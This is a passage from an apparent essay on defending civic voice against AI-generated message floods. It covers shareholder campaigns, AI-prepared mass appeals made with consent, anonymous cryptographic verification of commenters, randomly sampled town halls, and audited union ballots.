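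The group could put pressure on a government's suppliers by owning shares in them. In 2021 a small investment firm, Engine No. 1, won three seats on the board of the oil company Exxon while owning about 0.02 percent of its shares. It succeeded because large investment funds voted with it. A similar campaign might keep surveillance software from a dictator if the supplier's main shareholders agreed and no other company took the contract.

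In all these cases the group depends on someone else's power. It would have more power of its own if it acted for many people with their consent. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate individually with more than 5,000 couriers, as its own contract required. The filing fees alone came to about $9.5 million. Where the law entitles every claimant to a decision, an AI agent could prepare individual appeals against a cut in benefits for 50,000 claimants who consented. The government could respond by changing the law or using AI to reject the appeals, so this leverage may be temporary.

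The more a group relies on such consent, the more it resembles an organization with members. If those 50,000 people could also instruct the agent, dismiss it and talk to one another, they would have something close to a union with an AI staff.

### Proving that people are behind a message

Officials could restore some of the value of messages by checking that each one comes from a real person. The air district in Southern California is considering human verification for all comments, according to the magazine Planning. Demanding identity papers, the most obvious method, would exclude people who have none and expose people who have reason to hide. South Korea began requiring large websites to verify users' identities in 2007. In 2011 hackers stole the data of about 35 million users from one company, and the next year the Constitutional Court struck down the requirement.

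Cryptography offers a safer version. An issuer checks each person once and signs a secret number on that person's phone without seeing the number. When the person comments on a website, the phone proves that it holds a signed number and produces a code that stays the same on that site but differs on every other site. The site can then reject a second comment from the same person without learning who they are. Schroeder and colleagues favor this kind of verified but anonymous posting, though they warn that thieves can hijack verified accounts and that biometric checks such as face or eye scans threaten privacy.

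Suppose that in the example of the thousand letters, verification cut the chance of receiving them from an indifferent public from 70 percent to 10 percent and left the chance of receiving them from a concerned public at 80 percent. The letters would then raise the legislator's estimate from 20 to 67 percent. They would still be weaker evidence than letters that took an hour each to write, because a verified person may only have clicked a button. Some people would sell their clicks, and at $5 each a lobbyist could buy 20,000 for $100,000.

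The main danger to dissidents is the issuer of the credentials. A government that ran the system could refuse credentials to its opponents, issue a million to its own AI personas, and secretly keep a record linking codes to names. Even an honestly run system would do little to protect someone whose phone the police had seized. So verification seems reasonable for comments on heater rules in California, if people can choose among several independent issuers. Requiring it for all political speech would be much more dangerous, particularly where a government already punishes its critics.

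Officials can also avoid the flood by choosing whom to ask. Neblo organizes online town halls for members of Congress and personally invites a random sample of constituents, so a swarm can't simply sign up. He told a House subcommittee that a participant could pass the link to someone else, but that he thinks very few do (Committee on House Administration, *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, 2026). The drawback for organized groups is that the official also chooses the subject, and a government about to ban a union is unlikely to hold a town hall on the ban.

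An established organization can do some of this verification itself. A union could hold a secret ballot, have an outside auditor check it against the membership list, and tell parliament that 6,000 of its 10,000 members had voted to oppose a bill, without making any names public. Keeping the names private depends on the law, as it did in 1958, when the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to hand over its membership list. An AI-run group without members could not hold such a ballot and would have no list to protect.
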